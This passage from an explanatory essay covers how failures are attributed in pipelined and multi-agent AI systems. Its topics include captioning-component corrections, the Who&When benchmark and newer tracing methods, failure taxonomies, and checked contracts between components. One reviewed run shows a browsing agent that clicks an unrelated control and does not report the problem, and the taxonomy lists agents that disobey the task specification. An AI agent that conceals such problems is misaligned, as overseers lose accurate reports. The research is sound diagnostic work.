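| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but improving the reranker helped more. The estimated gains are optimistic, since a real repair would rarely match human judgement. Better ranking of the reranker's top ten captions also couldn't help with 19.2% of the photographs, because most workers found no good caption among those ten.

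Correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 percentage points, or seven photographs in 1,000. This drop could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can do harm. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and described a person instead. In another case, the list already included "horse", but none of the generated captions described the unusual scene, so correcting the list couldn't produce a good one.

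Sometimes all three components contributed to an error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had given "blender" a fairly low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. The engineer could reasonably repair any of the three, but can't tell from the messages which repair would help most on other photographs.

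Testing all the corrections cost $1,850. Almost half of that went to correcting the language model, though correcting it alone helped least. The method also requires messages that people can correct. A worker can delete "computer" from a list, but couldn't correct several thousand numbers from a residual stream.

### Naming the responsible agent and step

Every photograph passes through the captioning system's three components in the same order. In a multi-agent system, the agents may decide the order of their turns as they go, sometimes for more than 100 steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the faults in such runs. They built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 logs of failed tasks, taken from 127 multi-agent systems.

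Their definition of a decisive error resembles the rerun in the expense example. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent i acted at step t, let τ′ be the run that results from replacing that action with a correct one and continuing correctly from there. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the answer. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations before discussing them.

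The automated methods did badly. Giving GPT-4o the complete log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, but was only 53.5% accurate. Showing it one step at a time worked best for naming the decisive step, but was only 14.2% accurate. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. With the whole log, a model can compare the agents but may miss a small mistake among the details. Reading step by step, it examines each action closely but has to judge it without knowing what follows.

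The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the logs from one hand-built system, all three methods Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. A team deciding which agent to improve first could use that result even if many individual diagnoses were wrong.

### Results from 2026

Newer methods trace how information moves between steps. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a language model draw a graph of which steps used which earlier results, mark suspicious steps, and follow their effects towards the final answer. In one example, a system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings:

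- At step 12, the browsing agent retrieved a table that correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place.
- At step 16, another agent compared the rankings, but used the film just below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*, instead.
- At step 19, the system answered five. The correct answer was six.

The wrong answer appeared at step 19, but the method traced the error to step 16, as the benchmark's annotators had. When Deng and colleagues kept the same steps but removed the graph's links showing how errors spread, accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

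Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the final result, using handovers between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in their messages. A language model then reads the relevant steps in detail and the rest as a summary. Published in November, this method was the most accurate at naming the step, and the cheapest, among the methods they tested. They didn't include the method of Deng and colleagues, and the two papers used different language models, so the figures below don't amount to a ranking:

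| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang and colleagues, best of each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Accuracy at identifying the faulty step has more than tripled since 2025, but it remains low for long runs. LongRCA contains 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. Luo and colleagues' method came within five steps of the correct answer in only 36% of cases.

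The much higher scores on Who&When Pro come largely from how its creators built it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each, and kept those that then failed, so every failure has a known cause. Given the whole log and no graph, the same language model found the right step in about 70% of these cases and in 18% of the natural failures in Who&When. For any given method, an engineer with a naturally occurring failure should expect results closer to the method's Who&When score.

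### Testing a diagnosis

Some diagnoses scored as wrong may be as good as the benchmark's own answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the logs in Who&When and considered the correct answer uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans in turn, and each plan could fail for a different reason. In seven of the 14, the reviewers saw no clear error at the step labelled as faulty. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. These samples are small, but they suggest that part of the low accuracy comes from asking for a single faulty step in logs that don't have one.

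Ma and colleagues therefore test diagnoses by changing the run. Their method proposes a faulty step for each plan, edits the plan or an instruction that the coordinating agent sent, and reruns the system from that point. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% in a different system that solved mathematics problems. They also found that several edits could each make the same task succeed. If one of these edits leads to a repair that also works on other tasks, an engineer doesn't need to decide which edit corrects the true cause.

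Correcting one run, however, does not necessarily fix the system. If an engineer changes "entertainment" to "travel" for one taxi ride, the classifier may make the same mistake with the next. Deng and colleagues tested whether better diagnoses lead to lasting improvements. They took Trace2Skill, a program that uses an agent's past runs to rewrite the agent's instructions, and replaced its analysis of failed runs with their own. Across four settings, accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual analysis. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether their diagnoses lead to effective repairs.

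A diagnosis also has to distinguish faults in an agent's model from faults in the rest of the system. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, proposes rerunning a failed case while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If this doesn't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". This caution is meant to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool, which might stop the immediate errors but would cause new ones when somebody repaired the tool.

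### Failures between agents

Assigning blame to individual steps works poorly when two agents misunderstand each other. In one run that Ma and colleagues reviewed, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated control and didn't report the problem. Both made a mistake, and either could have prevented the failure. Five of the 14 uncertain cases involved coordination problems of this kind.

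Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. As *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, the classification has three main groups:

- **System design**, which includes agents that disobey the task's specification, repeat steps or lose the history of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents**, which includes agents that ignore one another's input or fail to ask for clarification.
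- **Verification**, which includes inadequate checking of results.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a verification failure in a system whose agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. Later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence. A repair could make the earlier agents report how strong their evidence is, or make the later agents check it. The messages don't show which agent is at fault, because that depends on whose job it was to check. In a second system, agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. Replacing one agent with a better one might not help, since the others could pressure it too.

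Some failures leave no wrong message in the log. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private information or act for different people. Its list of failures includes undiscovered capabilities, which the classification by Cemri and colleagues does not cover. If an agent has no information that another can translate a contract, it never requests a translation, and every message in the log may be correct. To find the fault, an engineer has to work out which message is missing, and needs a specification of how the agents are supposed to cooperate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes of a failure can interact.

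### Why readable messages may not be enough

An engineer can read a message in ordinary language without knowing what the next component can safely assume from it. Suppose the reader in the expense system writes "client dinner, €48", which could mean the full bill or one person's share. If the reader usually reports the full bill, the judge may work well for months, until a receipt that lists shares separately leads it to reject a valid claim. The interface was never characterised, because nobody had specified or tested what the amount meant.

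Components can also adapt to one another's errors, as in the correction cascades that the Google engineers described. If the company trains the classifier on the output of a reader that often mistakes "taxi" for "taxes", the classifier learns to put "taxes" under travel, and still does so after an engineer repairs the reader. Nushi and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when designers tune components to suppress the mistakes of earlier ones.

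Like concept values, the wording of a message can leak information. If the reader writes "approx." mostly for blurred taxi receipts, the classifier could learn to treat "approx." as a sign of travel. An engineer can test for this by rewriting messages without changing their meaning and checking whether later components still give the same results.

### Contracts between components

One remedy is to write down what may pass each boundary and have a program enforce it. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose checkpoints called symbolic seams, placed between components that may be neural networks or rule-based programs. Each seam works as a function:

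φ: T_in × C → T_out × Status × Trace

A seam between two components takes a message of a declared type, T_in, and a numbered version of the current rules, C. It returns a message of the type the next component expects, the result of the check, and a record of which rules it applied and on what evidence. In the expense system, the seam after the reader might require an amount, a currency, and a field stating whether the amount is the full bill or one person's share.

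If the company changes its limit for taxi rides, an engineer can update the rules in one place, test the decisions there, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. The engineer should also be able to replace the reader without changing the rest of the system, as long as the contract stays the same. Schuler and colleagues contrast this with retraining a single large model or editing instructions scattered over many prompts, where it is hard to know what to retest.

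A check at a seam can only catch violations of the contract. "Entertainment" is a valid category, so checking the message's type would miss the original mistake. Schuler and colleagues suggest that contracts for components whose outputs vary could also include statistical properties, such as how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. An engineer needs labelled examples to check those properties, and has to recheck them when the inputs change. A contract that guarantees 95% accuracy also doesn't show which claims the component gets wrong, or whether the next component fails on the same ones.

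Schuler and colleagues report no experiment. They cite existing systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, but describe these as mostly limited to particular domains and hard to deploy widely. They propose comparing designs by how far a change spreads, how much work it takes to check, and how often it breaks a contract. These measures would correspond closely to how much a repair changes and how much effort it takes to check. One of their open questions is how to write contracts that a program can check even when outputs vary.

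### Modular and end-to-end driving

Schuler and colleagues concede that training a whole system together can improve performance, because its parts can use connections that a fixed interface would remove. Self-driving cars illustrate the trade-off. In a modular design, one component detects objects, another plans the car's path, and a third controls the steering and brakes. In an end-to-end design, a single network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions.

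If a modular self-driving car brakes too late for a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the list of detected objects. If so, the fault is probably in a later component. In an end-to-end network without such a list, the engineer would have to trace the failure using the methods for dense networks. But the list may leave out something useful, such as the cyclist looking over one shoulder before turning. Adding it means changing the interface and every component that uses it, whereas an end-to-end network could learn to detect and use the cue from the images.

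In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend treating the AI components of systems such as self-driving cars as untrusted black boxes and checking their outputs while the system runs. They argue from engineering principles and present no measured comparison of modular and end-to-end cars. They also warn that a system's complexity and coupling can cause it to fail even when no component is faulty.

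A check on a car's vision may need its own neural network, since recognising a cyclist without one is difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that this network differ from the main one. Suppose each network misses 5% of cyclists in some difficult conditions. If their errors are independent, both miss one cyclist in 400. If they were trained on similar images and miss the same cyclists, both miss one in 20, and the second network adds no protection. Tested separately, each network would miss 5% in either case, so the engineer has to run both on the same images.
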